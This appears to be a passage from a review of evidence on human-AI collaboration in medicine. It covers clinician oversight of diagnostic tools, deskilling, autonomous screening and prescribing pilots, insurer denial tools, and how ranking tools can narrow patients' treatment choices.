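The best-known result of this kind is now old, dating from late 2023. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, randomly assigned 50 US physicians to diagnose up to six vignettes in an hour using conventional resources, either with or without GPT-4. Graders scored the physicians' possible diagnoses, the evidence they gave for and against them, their final diagnosis and their next steps. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 on its own scored 92%.

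That 92% comes from three runs on the same six cases, with a prompt that the researchers had refined beforehand. GPT-4 alone scored an estimated 16 percentage points higher than physicians without it, with a confidence interval from 2 to 30. Goh and colleagues suggested that physicians might do better with training in writing prompts, and others have suspected that physicians clung to their first impressions. *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that the trial tested neither explanation.

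Researchers then tried to improve how physicians and AI work together. For *From Tool to Teammate*, they built a custom version of GPT-4 and instructed it to collaborate with the physician on the diagnosis. Some physicians consulted it before forming their own opinion and some afterwards. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports that both arrangements outperformed conventional resources but not the AI alone. Results were similar for patient management. In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, a trial with 92 physicians, those with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it, but *AI Consilium* reports that they took longer and had no clear advantage over GPT-4 alone.

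The gap between physicians using AI and AI alone has persisted with a much stronger model. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025, since updated) describes a randomized study from April 2026 with 101 US generalist physicians. The cases were modeled on real questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists. Each physician wrote management plans for six cases: two without AI, two with access to GPT-5.4, and two with any resource they liked. Access to AI improved the plans, but physicians who used it still scored lower than many AI systems alone. They sent GPT-5.4 an average of 1.8 messages per case and often left its appropriate recommendations out of their plans.

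The scoring may exaggerate the difference. A plan lost points for each appropriate action it omitted, including counseling and follow-up, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that generalists may not have considered all of these actions their job. A busy doctor may also leave out a step because it seems obvious, whereas a chatbot can easily list every step.

Wu and colleagues also calculated how the physicians' plans would have scored if they had added every recommendation from GPT-5.4. The combined plans would have outscored both the physicians' own plans and GPT-5.4's answers to the physicians' brief questions, though the model did better with a carefully written prompt. This is good evidence that doctors know things the model misses, but weaker evidence for letting doctors veto its recommendations, since in this calculation they rejected nothing.

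### Why the combination falls short

The problem extends beyond medicine. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did 0.23 standard deviations worse (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39) than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. They did 0.64 standard deviations better than people working alone, so a study without an AI-only comparison can report a success where the AI alone would have done better. *From de‐skilling to up‐skilling* claims that human–AI teams outperform both partners, but much of the evidence it lists, such as better polyp detection with AI, shows only that doctors do better with AI than without it.

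The average combines very different results from different tasks. Adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 standard deviations where the AI was better than people, but where people were better, the combination outperformed people alone by 0.46. One set of experiments in the meta-analysis shows this difference with the same interface and an AI of the same accuracy. In sorting pictures of birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task also know when to trust themselves. A doctor might therefore improve on an AI tool's decisions in her own specialty but make them worse in other fields.

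These experiments predate most work with modern chatbots, and many of the participants were students or online workers. Results in medicine may not be very different, though. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* summarizes a meta-analysis by Liu and colleagues of 52 healthcare studies, which found that AI generally helped clinicians, but that clinicians using AI outperformed both clinicians alone and AI alone less often than expected.

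Radiologists are a clear example of under-reliance. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* reports a keynote by Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard Medical School, whose team studied 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. The AI outperformed 78% of them on one common measure of accuracy, but seeing its output did not improve their performance on average. According to *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz attribute this to two mistakes. Radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight. They also treated the AI's opinion as independent of their own, although both came from the same image and could be wrong for the same reason, such as a shadow that looks like a tumor.

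Doctors might learn to check AI tools better. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalyzed the 74 papers behind Vaccaro's results and found that most of the experiments lacked features that help people learn, such as telling them afterwards whether they had been right. Experiments that gave such feedback showed somewhat better combined performance, though the evidence for a difference was tentative. Hospitals would find it hard to give this feedback when outcomes take a long time to become known. A radiologist may learn from a biopsy within days that she misread a scan, but a urologist may wait ten years to learn whether a prostate cancer spreads.

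### What the comparisons leave out

In Goh's trial, clinicians had already examined the patients, chosen the relevant findings and written them up. For this reason, Goh and colleagues warn that their results do not justify diagnosis without physician oversight. A patient may forget to mention a drug, or may describe chest pain as indigestion, and a doctor in the room can ask again.

More realistic studies are beginning to appear. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, physicians listed the correct diagnosis among their top three in 65% of spoken consultations without AI and 75% with it. This result supports giving doctors the tool, but it doesn't show that an AI could have conducted the consultation.

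The need for a person to collect the facts also doesn't settle who should make the final decision. A nurse could examine the patient and enter the findings, and software could then diagnose more accurately than the doctor who reviews its answer. Anyone defending the doctor's veto has to show that she notices something the tool was not told, or judges the same facts better in the cases where the tool fails.

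How many of the tool's errors a clinician can catch depends on whether the two make different mistakes. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) argues that this decides whether a second check is useful, and that hospitals should audit it. Suppose a tool is wrong in 10% of cases and a doctor in 25%. If their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong in only 2.5% of cases. If the doctor is wrong whenever the tool is, she can't correct any of its errors. Chanda's figures fall between these extremes, with physicians initially wrong in 48% of the decisions where CORA was wrong and 27% of those where it was right.

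Omissions are particularly hard to catch, because a doctor who reads a list of sensible recommendations may approve each one without noticing that an urgent test is missing. Wu and colleagues found potentially severe errors in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the AI system, and more than 80% of these errors were omissions.

The second check can also come from another AI model. Wu and colleagues had AI models review each other's plans, and this sometimes reduced errors, especially when a strong model reviewed last and the models came from different companies. If a human check served only to catch errors, a hospital might do better to use a second model instead.

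But some decisions, such as the prostate cancer patient's choice of treatment, have no single correct answer for a second model to find. A benchmark can score whether a plan mentions surgery, but not whether surgery is right for him, because that depends on what he wants and somebody has to ask him. This is probably the best reason to keep a clinician involved, and it would still apply if the software made no factual errors.

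Someone must also be responsible for the decision, and *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making* lists the inability to bear responsibility among AI's weaknesses. But a hospital can be responsible for a machine without having a doctor check every result, as it is for an automatic blood analyzer. If a doctor has no realistic way to spot an error, requiring her to sign off gives the patient someone to blame without making the patient any safer.

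### How the check weakens with use

Doctors may check an AI tool's results less carefully over time. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) examined how radiologists used an AI tool for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs, in ordinary practice. Their disagreement with the tool fell sharply and then leveled off. They may have learned when to trust it, or they may have begun checking less carefully. They accepted negative results more readily than positive ones, but follow-up scans were more likely to support their decision when they overruled a negative than a positive.

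If doctors defer more, accuracy approaches that of the tool, because both c and w fall toward zero. The hospital then pays for a check that has almost no effect on accuracy. Loss of skill could be worse, because doctors who still overrule the tool but have become poorer judges would correct fewer of its errors and might spoil more of its right answers.

The main evidence for such a loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025; reviewed in Zhou, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*) studied whether regular work with AI affects what doctors find without it. They analyzed 1,443 colonoscopies performed without AI by 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centers, according to The Decoder. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of these examinations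 before the centers introduced AI and in 22.4% afterwards. The confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, according to HMP Global Learning Network.

A six-point fall would matter to patients, but this study can't establish that AI caused it, because the researchers compared two periods and did not randomly assign doctors to work with AI. The drop remained after they adjusted for patients' age and sex, but other differences between the periods, such as heavier workloads or patients with fewer adenomas, could still explain some of it. The study also covered only one AI system and a small group of doctors.

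Even if the effect is real, it concerns examinations without AI. It suggests that detection could suffer when the system is down or a doctor moves to a clinic that lacks it, but patients examined with AI may still be better off than before. It doesn't show whether these endoscopists had also become worse at recognizing the AI's mistakes, which matters most for the value of their check. It seems likely that the two skills decline together, since spotting a polyp that the software has missed is much the same task as spotting one without software.

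### Tools that already act with less review

A hospital can let the AI handle some cases and leave the rest to people, instead of having a doctor check every output. Rajpurkar proposes that AI read the images it is confident about and that clinicians read the others, seeing the AI's opinion only when they are unsure. There is little direct evidence on such arrangements. Only three experiments in Vaccaro's meta-analysis divided a task between people and AI in advance, and their average result was positive but could have been due to chance.

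In 2018 the FDA authorized IDx-DR, software that screens adults with diabetes for diabetic eye disease. It examines photographs of the retina and either refers the patient to an eye specialist or recommends another screening in a year. No specialist has to interpret the images first. The main safeguard is the software's narrow task. It looks for one disease in a defined group of patients, and a positive result leads to an examination by a specialist. A false negative is more dangerous than a false positive, because nobody may look at that patient's eyes again for a year.

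Breast screening trials are much larger, though a person is still involved in every case. In many European programs, two radiologists read each mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results of MASAI, a Swedish trial with 105,934 women. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10 (AusDoc, *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*). The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

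This arrangement reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44% and found 29% more cancers without more false alarms, according to The ASCO Post. The final analysis covered interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening and before the next one is due. HealthDay (2026) gives rates of 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 with standard double reading, or about 82 women against 93 in groups of roughly 53,000. The trial was designed to show that AI-supported screening was no worse than standard double reading, and it did, but the 12% reduction in interval cancers is less certain.

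MASAI is strong evidence that software can safely replace the second reader for most women. It had no group in which software read alone, so it doesn't measure what the remaining radiologist contributes. AJMC quotes Gommers as saying that the results potentially justify using AI to ease radiologists' workloads, which is a more modest claim than saying radiologists are no longer needed.

Utah has gone furthest toward removing the doctor, at least on paper. At the start of 2026 the state launched a pilot in which Doctronic's software renews prescriptions for patients with chronic conditions. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reports that the pilot covers 190 common drugs and excludes pain medication, ADHD medication and injections. The software passes uncertain cases to a physician, and physicians review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of drug.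 After that, renewals in the class can go straight to the pharmacy. Doctronic also has malpractice insurance that holds the software to the same standard as a physician.

Physicians have so far continued to review the software's recommendations, and TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* covers the first five months. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, they wanted more information, such as laboratory results. So in about 6 or 7 of every 100 requests, the software would have renewed a drug when a physician would first have asked for more information. The software referred the remaining 28% of requests to a physician, who considered almost a third of those referrals overcautious.

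These figures provide little evidence about safety. A doctor's request for a blood test doesn't show that the renewal would have caused harm, and doctors who agreed with the software may have missed problems because they relied on information it had gathered. The state would need to know what happened to the patients afterwards, and how often the same problems occur when doctors renew prescriptions in the usual way, which they sometimes do quickly between appointments.

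Utah's Medical Licensing Board asked the state in April to suspend the pilot, saying that it had learned of the agreement only after it was made and that renewals require clinical reassessment. The state's AI office replied that physicians were still reviewing every recommendation and that the software could not start or change a treatment. *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the board still wanted the pilot halted in July. *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that Utah had waived the legal requirements blocking the pilot and that the FDA had signaled it did not plan to intervene. Michelle Mello of Stanford has criticized the contract as unclear about who is accountable if patients are injured. She also warns that a vendor may substantially change a tool after it is accepted, without the scrutiny it first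 received.

### What results would settle the question

A fair test compares clinicians alone, clinicians with the tool, and the tool alone. It should count dangerous errors separately, because a doctor's check that prevents one death is worthwhile even if it introduces ten trivial errors. Researchers can estimate how the tool would perform alone, without risk to patients, by recording what it would have done while doctors treat patients as usual. The results that would favor a clinician's check or the tool alone differ by task.

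| Task | Would favor letting the tool act alone | Would favor keeping the clinician's check |
|---|---|---|
| Reading screening images | Patients with low-risk scores have no more missed disease when nobody reads their images | Readers find serious disease in low-risk images often enough to justify their false alarms |
| Diagnosing a new problem | The tool beats doctors who use it, starting from real conversations and incomplete records | Doctors correct more of the tool's dangerous errors than they introduce |
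| Renewing a prescription | Automatic renewals lead to no more drug injuries than reviewed ones, and fewer missed doses | Reviewers prevent injuries by finding facts that the software did not collect |
| Choosing between reasonable treatments | Patients who use the tool alone understand their options as well and regret their choice no more often | Patients choose differently, and are more content later, after a clinician asks what matters to them |

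For reading images, the evidence already favors less human review than hospitals have traditionally required, though it doesn't yet support breast screening with no human reader. For diagnosis, the tool alone often scores best in studies, but it's unclear how much of that lead would remain with real patients. Treatment choices are the hardest to test, because a trial would have to follow patients for years to find out whether they got a treatment they could live with. The studies in which AI outscored doctors did not measure that outcome.

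## How a tool can narrow treatment options, and what patients fear

The man with prostate cancer can weigh surveillance, surgery and radiotherapy only if his doctor mentions all three and his insurer will pay for the one he prefers. Options narrow when a doctor does not offer a medically reasonable treatment or the patient cannot obtain it. An AI tool could contribute to this even if its output is correct, so accuracy studies would miss the problem. Its estimate of the man's risk could be accurate and surveillance could be a sensible choice, yet he might never hear about radiotherapy.

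### What patients say about choice

For *Patient apprehensions about the use of artificial intelligence in healthcare* (2021), Richardson, Smith and colleagues held 15 focus groups with 87 US patients between November 2019 and February 2020. The participants were mostly hopeful about AI in medicine, but they worried about choice, safety, cost, biased data and security. They wanted to be able to refuse AI in their care and to dispute or correct recommendations they believed were wrong. One participant said that some people won't want what the AI comes up with and "might need alternates". Others feared that insurers would pay only for treatments the AI supported, which would reduce doctors' discretion.

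These patients were imagining future uses of AI, since none of them knew of any that had affected their care. They were also not representative of the country, as 93% were white and nearly half had worked in healthcare. Richardson and colleagues don't say how many people raised each concern, so a hospital can learn from the study what patients might object to, but not how many would. *Exploring Primary Care Patients' Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, a later review, lists the same wish to correct the AI's recommendations, but its wording is so close to Richardson's that it probably isn't separate evidence.

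Two German studies found a more specific worry, that the doctor's check will become a formality. Karger (2026), in *Patients' Perspectives on the Implementation of AI in Radiological Diagnostics*, asked 34 patients in seven focus groups to imagine that they might have multiple sclerosis and needed a scan. All but three would choose a radiology practice that uses AI, provided the radiologist remained responsible for the diagnosis. They wanted the radiologist to reach an independent diagnosis that took account of them as individuals, but doubted that this would happen. One participant described a chain of doctors, each taking the previous one's approval as a reason not to look again. A urologist would do the same by treating a pathologist's release of an AI report as a second opinion.

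Most of the 35 patients in *Artificial Intelligence in Medical Care* (Gundlack, Negash and colleagues, 2025) had chronic diseases. A 29-year-old patient described what is known as automation complacency, fearing that a doctor would sign without checking because the program was usually so reliable. The patient thought that staff shortages made this more dangerous.

For *Human-AI Interaction in Kidney Transplant Decision Support Systems*, Sassi, Eickmann and colleagues (2026) interviewed 36 patients with a kidney transplant. Most had lived with their transplant for more than ten years, so they had long experience of treatment decisions. Twenty-eight of the 36 feared that AI would make treatment less personalized. Thirty trusted their doctor more than the software with final treatment decisions, six had mixed views, and nobody trusted the software more. But some expected AI to find treatments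 that a doctor might overlook. A 55-year-old man said it could show people possibilities that hadn't occurred to them.

The survey closest to the prostate cancer case is *Lower trust in artificial intelligence than physicians coexists with high willingness* (Chai, Abraham and colleagues, 2026). In it, 110 men on active surveillance rated their trust in urologists at a median of 8 out of 10 and their trust in healthcare AI at 6. The men also imagined that a doctor had confirmed they could have either treatment or surveillance, and that an AI then recommended one of the two. Only four would refuse to consider a recommendation for surveillance, and five would refuse to consider one for treatment. Three would accept surveillance on the AI's recommendation alone, but none would accept treatment that way. The most common response was to consider the advice and then talk to their doctor.

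This is less reassuring than it looks, because the men in the scenario already knew that they had two options. A patient whose doctor mentions only surveillance has no reason to ask about anything else. The men surveyed were also probably unusually well informed, since Chai and colleagues recruited mainly through a newsletter for surveillance patients and estimate that 5.5% of its readers responded. All of them were already on surveillance, which may have made them more willing to accept advice to continue it.

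### How common each fear is

Patients in these studies describe several ways of losing a choice. Their doctor may stop offering alternatives, or their insurer may refuse to pay for them. They may be unable to contest the tool's output, or they may differ so much from the patients in its data that the advice doesn't suit them. A safeguard against one of these problems may do nothing about the others.

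The largest survey figures concern patients' fear of how insurers will use AI. YouGov's *Are Americans ready to trust AI with their health insurance?* reports that in March 2025, 55% of 1,181 insured US adults distrusted AI to evaluate and approve claims, while 30% trusted it. TechTarget's *7 in 10 patients concerned AI will drive unfair claims denials* reports another poll, in which 67% of 600 insured adults feared that AI could unfairly deny them care. Zyter\|TruCare, which sells software to health plans, commissioned that poll, so YouGov's figure is probably the better guide.

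The best survey on whether patients can object covers a slightly different matter. *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* (Yam, Pasquini and Kikuchi, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults, in which 53% thought they had little or no say over whether a provider used AI in their care, and 63% wanted more say. A patient could have no say over the software and still choose their treatment freely, or the reverse.

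| Fear | Nearest figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor stops offering alternatives | 28 of 36 transplant patients (Sassi and colleagues) | Fear of less personalized treatment |
| | 48% of 110 men on surveillance (Chai and colleagues) | Concern about a lack of human oversight |
| The insurer refuses alternatives | 55% of 1,181 insured adults (YouGov) | Distrust of AI to evaluate and approve claims |
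| The patient can't contest the output | 53% of 3,488 adults (Yam and colleagues) | Little or no say over whether a provider uses AI |
| An unusual patient doesn't fit the data | No figure | Comments in focus groups |

None of these surveys asked people whether they feared losing a treatment option, so it is unclear how common that fear is. The surveys' questions and samples also differ too much to rank the fears by percentage. Americans have become warier of medical AI in general. In a poll for Ohio State University's medical center, SSRS found 42% open to AI in their care in January 2026, down from 52% in 2024.

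Surveys may also miss patients who would never think of objecting. Arbelaez Ossa (2025), in *Exploring Patient Participation in AI-Supported Health Care*, reports interviews with 21 hospital outpatients in Basel and 21 professionals who work on medical AI. Many of the patients saw AI as too complex for them and left it to their doctors. One said that a patient comes in, receives an offer, and can hardly do anything differently. Some of the professionals agreed that patients should stay out of it. If many of a clinic's patients are like this, a right to ask for alternatives will help them little because they won't use it, so the doctor has to raise the alternatives.

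Participants in several focus groups feared that they wouldn't fit the data. One of Richardson's participants asked what would happen if the AI was given something new to it. Another observed that doctors often blame an overweight patient's symptoms on weight and skip other tests. An AI trained on those doctors' decisions would do the same, but one without that assumption might do better. So a tool could narrow or widen the same patient's options, depending on how its developers built it.

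### Ranking treatments by a single outcome

A tool that ranks treatments needs some standard for what makes one better than another. McDougall (2019), in *Computer knows best?*, discusses this problem using Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that generated treatment recommendations for cancer patients. She objects to value judgements that are fixed, so the ranking stays the same whatever the patient cares about, and covert, so doctor and patient can't see that anyone made them. She warns that such systems could return medicine to paternalism, with the computer replacing the doctor as the one who knows best.

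As a remedy, McDougall proposes value flexibility, which means that a tool can change its ranking according to what the patient cares about. She thinks AI designed this way could help by making patient and doctor consider the patient's values explicitly. She makes an ethical argument about a type of system and doesn't measure which treatments Watson's users offered or left out.

Ezio Di Nucci disputed McDougall's argument, and *Watson, autonomy and value flexibility* (Debrabander and Mertes, 2021) revisits the debate. One objection is that McDougall confuses AI with machine learning. This may be right about the terms, but it does little to remove the problem, because programmers who write rules by hand also have to decide whether a year of life outweighs incontinence.

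Machine learning could make predictions more personal, because it can draw on far more data about each patient. A model might estimate that a particular man's risk of incontinence after surgery is 12%, instead of giving him the average for his age. That would be useful, but somebody would still have to ask him how much he dreads incontinence. A developer could try to predict his preferences from the choices of similar men, but those choices partly reflect which treatments were available where the men lived.

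The strongest objection is that Watson only recommended treatments, which the doctor and patient could reject. A fixed ranking would do little harm if they always treated it as evidence about one outcome and then had a proper conversation. But clinicians and patients often simply follow the advice they get, as the experiments with wrong advice and Scherr's study of prostate cancer patients showed. So McDougall's critics are right that the tool only advises, but her account is probably closer to what happens in a busy clinic.

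### When the order changes

A small calculation shows how much the choice of standard matters. The table gives invented results for 100 men like the patient after 15 years under each treatment. (A developer could look for real figures in ProtecT, a trial that randomly assigned men with localized prostate cancer to monitoring, surgery or radiotherapy.)

| Treatment | Have not died of prostate cancer | Lasting urinary leakage | Lasting loss of erections |
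|---|---|---|---|
| Surgery | 98 | 22 | 65 |
| Radiotherapy | 97 | 6 | 50 |
| Surveillance | 96 | 8 | 40 |

A tool that ranks by survival alone puts surgery first, radiotherapy second and surveillance last. Now let w be how bad the man considers one lasting side effect compared with one death from prostate cancer. If w is 0.05, he considers 20 cases of a side effect as bad as one death. Each treatment then gets a score:

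score = men who have not died of prostate cancer − w × (cases of leakage + cases of lost erections)

This gives 98 − 87w for surgery, 97 − 56w for radiotherapy and 96 − 48w for surveillance. Surgery and radiotherapy tie where

98 − 87w = 97 − 56w

31w = 1

w ≈ 0.032

Solving for the other two pairs in the same way gives the full order:

| Weight on side effects (w) | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
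| Below 0.032 | Surgery | Radiotherapy | Surveillance |
| 0.032 to 0.051 | Radiotherapy | Surgery | Surveillance |
| 0.051 to 0.125 | Radiotherapy | Surveillance | Surgery |
| Above 0.125 | Surveillance | Radiotherapy | Surgery |

Each treatment is the best choice for some men. A man who would accept a great many side effects to prevent one death should have surgery, and a man who considers eight side effects as bad as a death should be at the point of choosing surveillance. The tool that ranks by survival has in effect set w at zero for both men, giving side effects no weight. If it also shows only its first choice, their doctors won't see that radiotherapy would lead to only one more death per 100 men.

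A single weight for all side effects is still too crude. Suppose the man worries about leakage but not sexual function. Surgery ranks first until his weight on leakage reaches about 0.06, and radiotherapy ranks first after that. Surveillance never ranks first, because in this table it has more deaths and slightly more leakage than radiotherapy. For another man, who cares only about sexual function, surveillance ranks first once his weight passes 0.10. Both men would say on a questionnaire that side effects matter to them, yet they may need different treatments. The table also has no column for bowel problems or the patient's unease about leaving a tumor in place, and a tool can't weigh factors its developers left out.

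The calculation also shows when a risk estimate should affect the choice. If the man's cancer were dangerous enough to make the survival gaps five times as wide, surgery would stay first until w reached 0.16, and surveillance would come first only above 0.625. Very few men would have reason to choose surveillance. If there were no survival gap, surveillance would come first for anyone with any concern about the two side effects. NICE finds no demonstrated difference in prostate cancer deaths at ten years, so for many men, a tool that ranks treatments by survival could show a clear winner based on differences that may be too small to establish.

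### Treatments the model can't suggest

A model that chooses among surveillance, surgery and radiotherapy can't recommend a fourth option, however well it performs on those three. It would leave out focal therapy, for example, which destroys only the part of the prostate that contains the tumor, even for a man whose doctor would judge it suitable. It would also leave out any treatment that came into use after the developers collected their data. A tool that draws on guidelines likewise can't pass on a recommendation that the guidelines don't yet contain.

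Gaps in training data cause a less visible problem. Karger notes that developers train most medical AI on data from high-income countries, and that these data often underrepresent minority groups. A model trained on few patients like the one being treated may still list every treatment but estimate their outcomes poorly. It could then rank a useful treatment too low. ArteraAI Prostate's validation study included few African American men, which shows that data can be limited even for a tool with FDA authorization.

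Errors in medical records could also narrow a patient's options. One of Richardson's participants had found procedures in their own chart that never took place. If a record wrongly listed earlier pelvic radiotherapy, a program might rule out further radiotherapy, and a patient who saw only the final recommendation would have no chance to correct the mistake. This is a good practical reason to let patients see which facts about them went into a recommendation, whether or not they understand how the model works.

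A model can't output a category it doesn't have, but whether patients lose anything as a result depends on the doctor. A urologist who offers focal therapy will probably mention it anyway, while a general hospital that relies on the tool to know about new treatments may not.

### When the doctor stops looking

A doctor who gets one plausible suggestion may stop looking for others. Something similar happened in the experiment with Turkish radiology residents, when falsely low AI estimates led the early residents not to pursue suspicious lesions. If the patients had been real, some would have lost the chance of a timely biopsy.

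That study had correct answers. In the prostate cancer case, the narrowing of options may be harder for the doctor to notice, because the tool's first suggestion is reasonable. A urologist who agrees with "surveillance" has no error to find. She has to remember that two other treatments are also reasonable, which is less likely in a crowded clinic. If she also worries about liability for departing from the tool, she has another reason not to consider them.

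Patients seem to expect this. One of Karger's participants imagined a doctor who sees the AI result, acts on it and moves on, without looking closely at the patient. Most participants in the groups doubted that doctors would spend the time saved by AI on longer conversations. They could be wrong, since a urologist who no longer has to write her own notes may have more time to discuss surgery and radiotherapy. That depends on whether the hospital uses the saved time for the same patient or for an extra appointment.

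### One model in many hospitals

Patients can normally get around one doctor's habits by seeing another. In Karger's scenarios, when a doctor doubted the AI's diagnosis, most participants wanted a third opinion, usually with a physician reviewing the result again. This is sensible, but it helps less if the next doctor uses the same software.

Suppose that two doctors each independently fail to mention radiotherapy to 30% of suitable men. A man who sees both has a 9% chance (0.3 × 0.3) of not hearing about it from either. If every omission instead comes from a model that both doctors follow, the chance stays at 30%, even after the second appointment. If the model causes omissions for 15% of men and the doctors' own habits bring each doctor's total to 30%, the chance is about 18%, twice as high as with independent doctors.

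In all three cases, each doctor omits radiotherapy 30% of the time, so a hospital that audited only its own consultations would see no difference between the cases. The loss appears only when someone compares hospitals or follows patients who went to more than one.

This argument applies to any widely used source of advice, including a national guideline. Uniform advice can also widen choice. If men in one region rarely hear about radiotherapy because few local doctors provide it, a common model that lists all three treatments would give them more options than they have now. Uniformity is a problem when the shared output leaves something out. No one has yet measured how often patients who seek second opinions encounter the same model twice, so the claim that this narrows their options is an inference from how software spreads.

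### When the insurer uses the prediction

An insurer can refuse a treatment that the doctor has recommended and the patient wants. Richardson's participants worried about this before the best-known lawsuits began. They also feared that insurers would use predictions to discover patients' unknown illnesses and then raise their premiums.

The central case concerns nH Predict, a tool that UnitedHealthcare allegedly used to deny care to elderly patients against the recommendations of medical staff. According to YouGov, the plaintiffs allege that nine in ten denials were later overturned, which they treat as a 90% error rate. UnitedHealth says the tool is only a guide and doesn't make final coverage decisions. Hospitals describe their own tools in much the same way, but this description doesn't establish how much the reviewer thought independently, whether at an insurer or a hospital. The case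 was still open in March 2025, and the allegations in it are not findings.

The alleged 90% figure can't describe the denials that patients accepted, because an insurer reverses a denial only if someone challenges it. People presumably challenge the denials that look most clearly wrong, which would make the error rate among all denials lower than 90%. But the wrong denials that nobody challenges remain in force.

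Many people don't challenge insurance denials. The Commonwealth Fund, a health research foundation, surveyed US adults aged 19 to 64 in the second half of 2025. Among the 4,589 with private insurance, 21% said they or a family member had been denied doctor-recommended care in the past year, according to SSRS's *Findings from the Commonwealth Fund 2025 Affordability Survey*. The American Hospital Association's *Survey finds 1 in 5 privately insured adults reported coverage denials* (2026) reports that only about half of them appealed. Some were unsure they had the right to appeal or doubted that it would matter.

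The harm from denials is fairly clear. Insurers often require approval before treatment begins. According to the Commonwealth Fund's *How Health Insurance Coverage Denials Affect Americans*, refusals at that stage delayed care for 41% of the people who experienced one. Of the same group, 28% had a health problem get worse and 63% reported worry or anxiety. These figures are self-reported, and the survey doesn't separate denials that involved AI from the rest, so it can't show whether AI has made refusals more common. It also excludes people over 64, the group at the center of the nH Predict case.

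Two sets of rules address insurers' use of such tools. Medicare requires the private plans it pays for to judge medical necessity on the individual patient's circumstances, so a prediction based on other patients can't by itself justify a refusal. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, requires a licensed physician or other qualified health professional to make any denial based on medical necessity. Both rules require a person's judgment before a refusal, which will help if that person reads the file. A reviewer who has two minutes for each case and sees the prediction first could formally comply while adding very little.

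A patient can challenge an insurer's refusal more easily than a doctor's failure to mention a treatment. A man who receives a letter refusing radiotherapy knows that the treatment exists and that someone has refused it, so he can appeal or ask his doctor to. He has no refusal to appeal if his urologist never mentioned radiotherapy.

The two routes could also combine. If insurers paid only for the treatment that a hospital's tool ranked first, as Richardson's participants feared, the ranking would become a coverage rule. Doctors could still recommend something else, but that would do little for patients who couldn't pay for it themselves. The lawsuits over claims tools don't show that insurers have gone this far.

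### Doctors narrow options too

Doctors can narrow treatment options too, so it would be unfair to compare an AI tool with an ideal doctor who explains every option. A urologist operates and a radiation oncologist gives radiotherapy, so each knows one treatment much better than the other and may prefer it for that reason. Treatment habits also differ between regions. The doctors in Scherr's study, who went mainly by age and tissue findings, adapted no more to patients' values than the software McDougall criticizes. Some of Sassi's transplant patients already felt left out of decisions about their treatment. A 38-year-old woman said she would like a doctor to ask whether she had understood and agreed, but she didn't expect it.

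Some patients hope that software will be fairer than people. One of Gundlack's participants thought that an AI would have no profit motive and would follow the rules. Karger's participants feared that companies would adjust their algorithms to suit their own interests. Both are possible, and a patient can't tell from the output which has happened.

Decision aids are the established way to widen a patient's choice. These leaflets, videos or programs set out the reasonable options with their likely benefits and harms, and usually help the patient work out which of these matter most. Patients who use one generally know more about their options afterwards. The ranking calculation above could be part of such an aid if the man set the weights himself and saw the order change. He might find that he would choose radiotherapy under almost any weight he considered reasonable, or that his choice depended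 entirely on how he felt about sexual function. Either would be a good start to the conversation with his urologist.

An LLM can add options more cheaply, since a doctor can simply ask it for everything that a patient like this might reasonably consider. The experiments with GPT-5.4 and the consultation copilot give some support for this, though they concerned missed actions and diagnoses. They don't show that patients choose among more treatments, but an extra item on a doctor's list is at least a chance to discuss it. (US device rules also treat a list of options differently from a single recommendation.)

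Longer lists have drawbacks. The patients in Arbelaez Ossa's study already felt unable to judge AI, and a page of eight treatments with percentages could lead them to leave the whole decision to the doctor. An LLM may also include treatments that the hospital doesn't provide or that are unsuitable for the patient, and someone then has to explain why the patient can't have them. For the man with prostate cancer, three options with a plain account of how each might change his daily life would probably be more useful than a complete list.

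### Which kinds of narrowing have evidence behind them

To demonstrate narrowing, a study has to show that the tool caused a patient to lose a reasonable option. The experiment with Turkish residents comes closest, but it used invented patients and deliberately wrong estimates, so it shows only how narrowing can happen, not how often it happens in hospitals.

It is well documented that some patients go without care their doctors recommended after insurers refuse to cover it, but the cause of these refusals is disputed. The surveys don't record how insurers reached their decisions, and the claim that nH Predict drove refusals is still an allegation. Court records or insurers' own files could settle this by showing how often reviewers departed from the tool's prediction.

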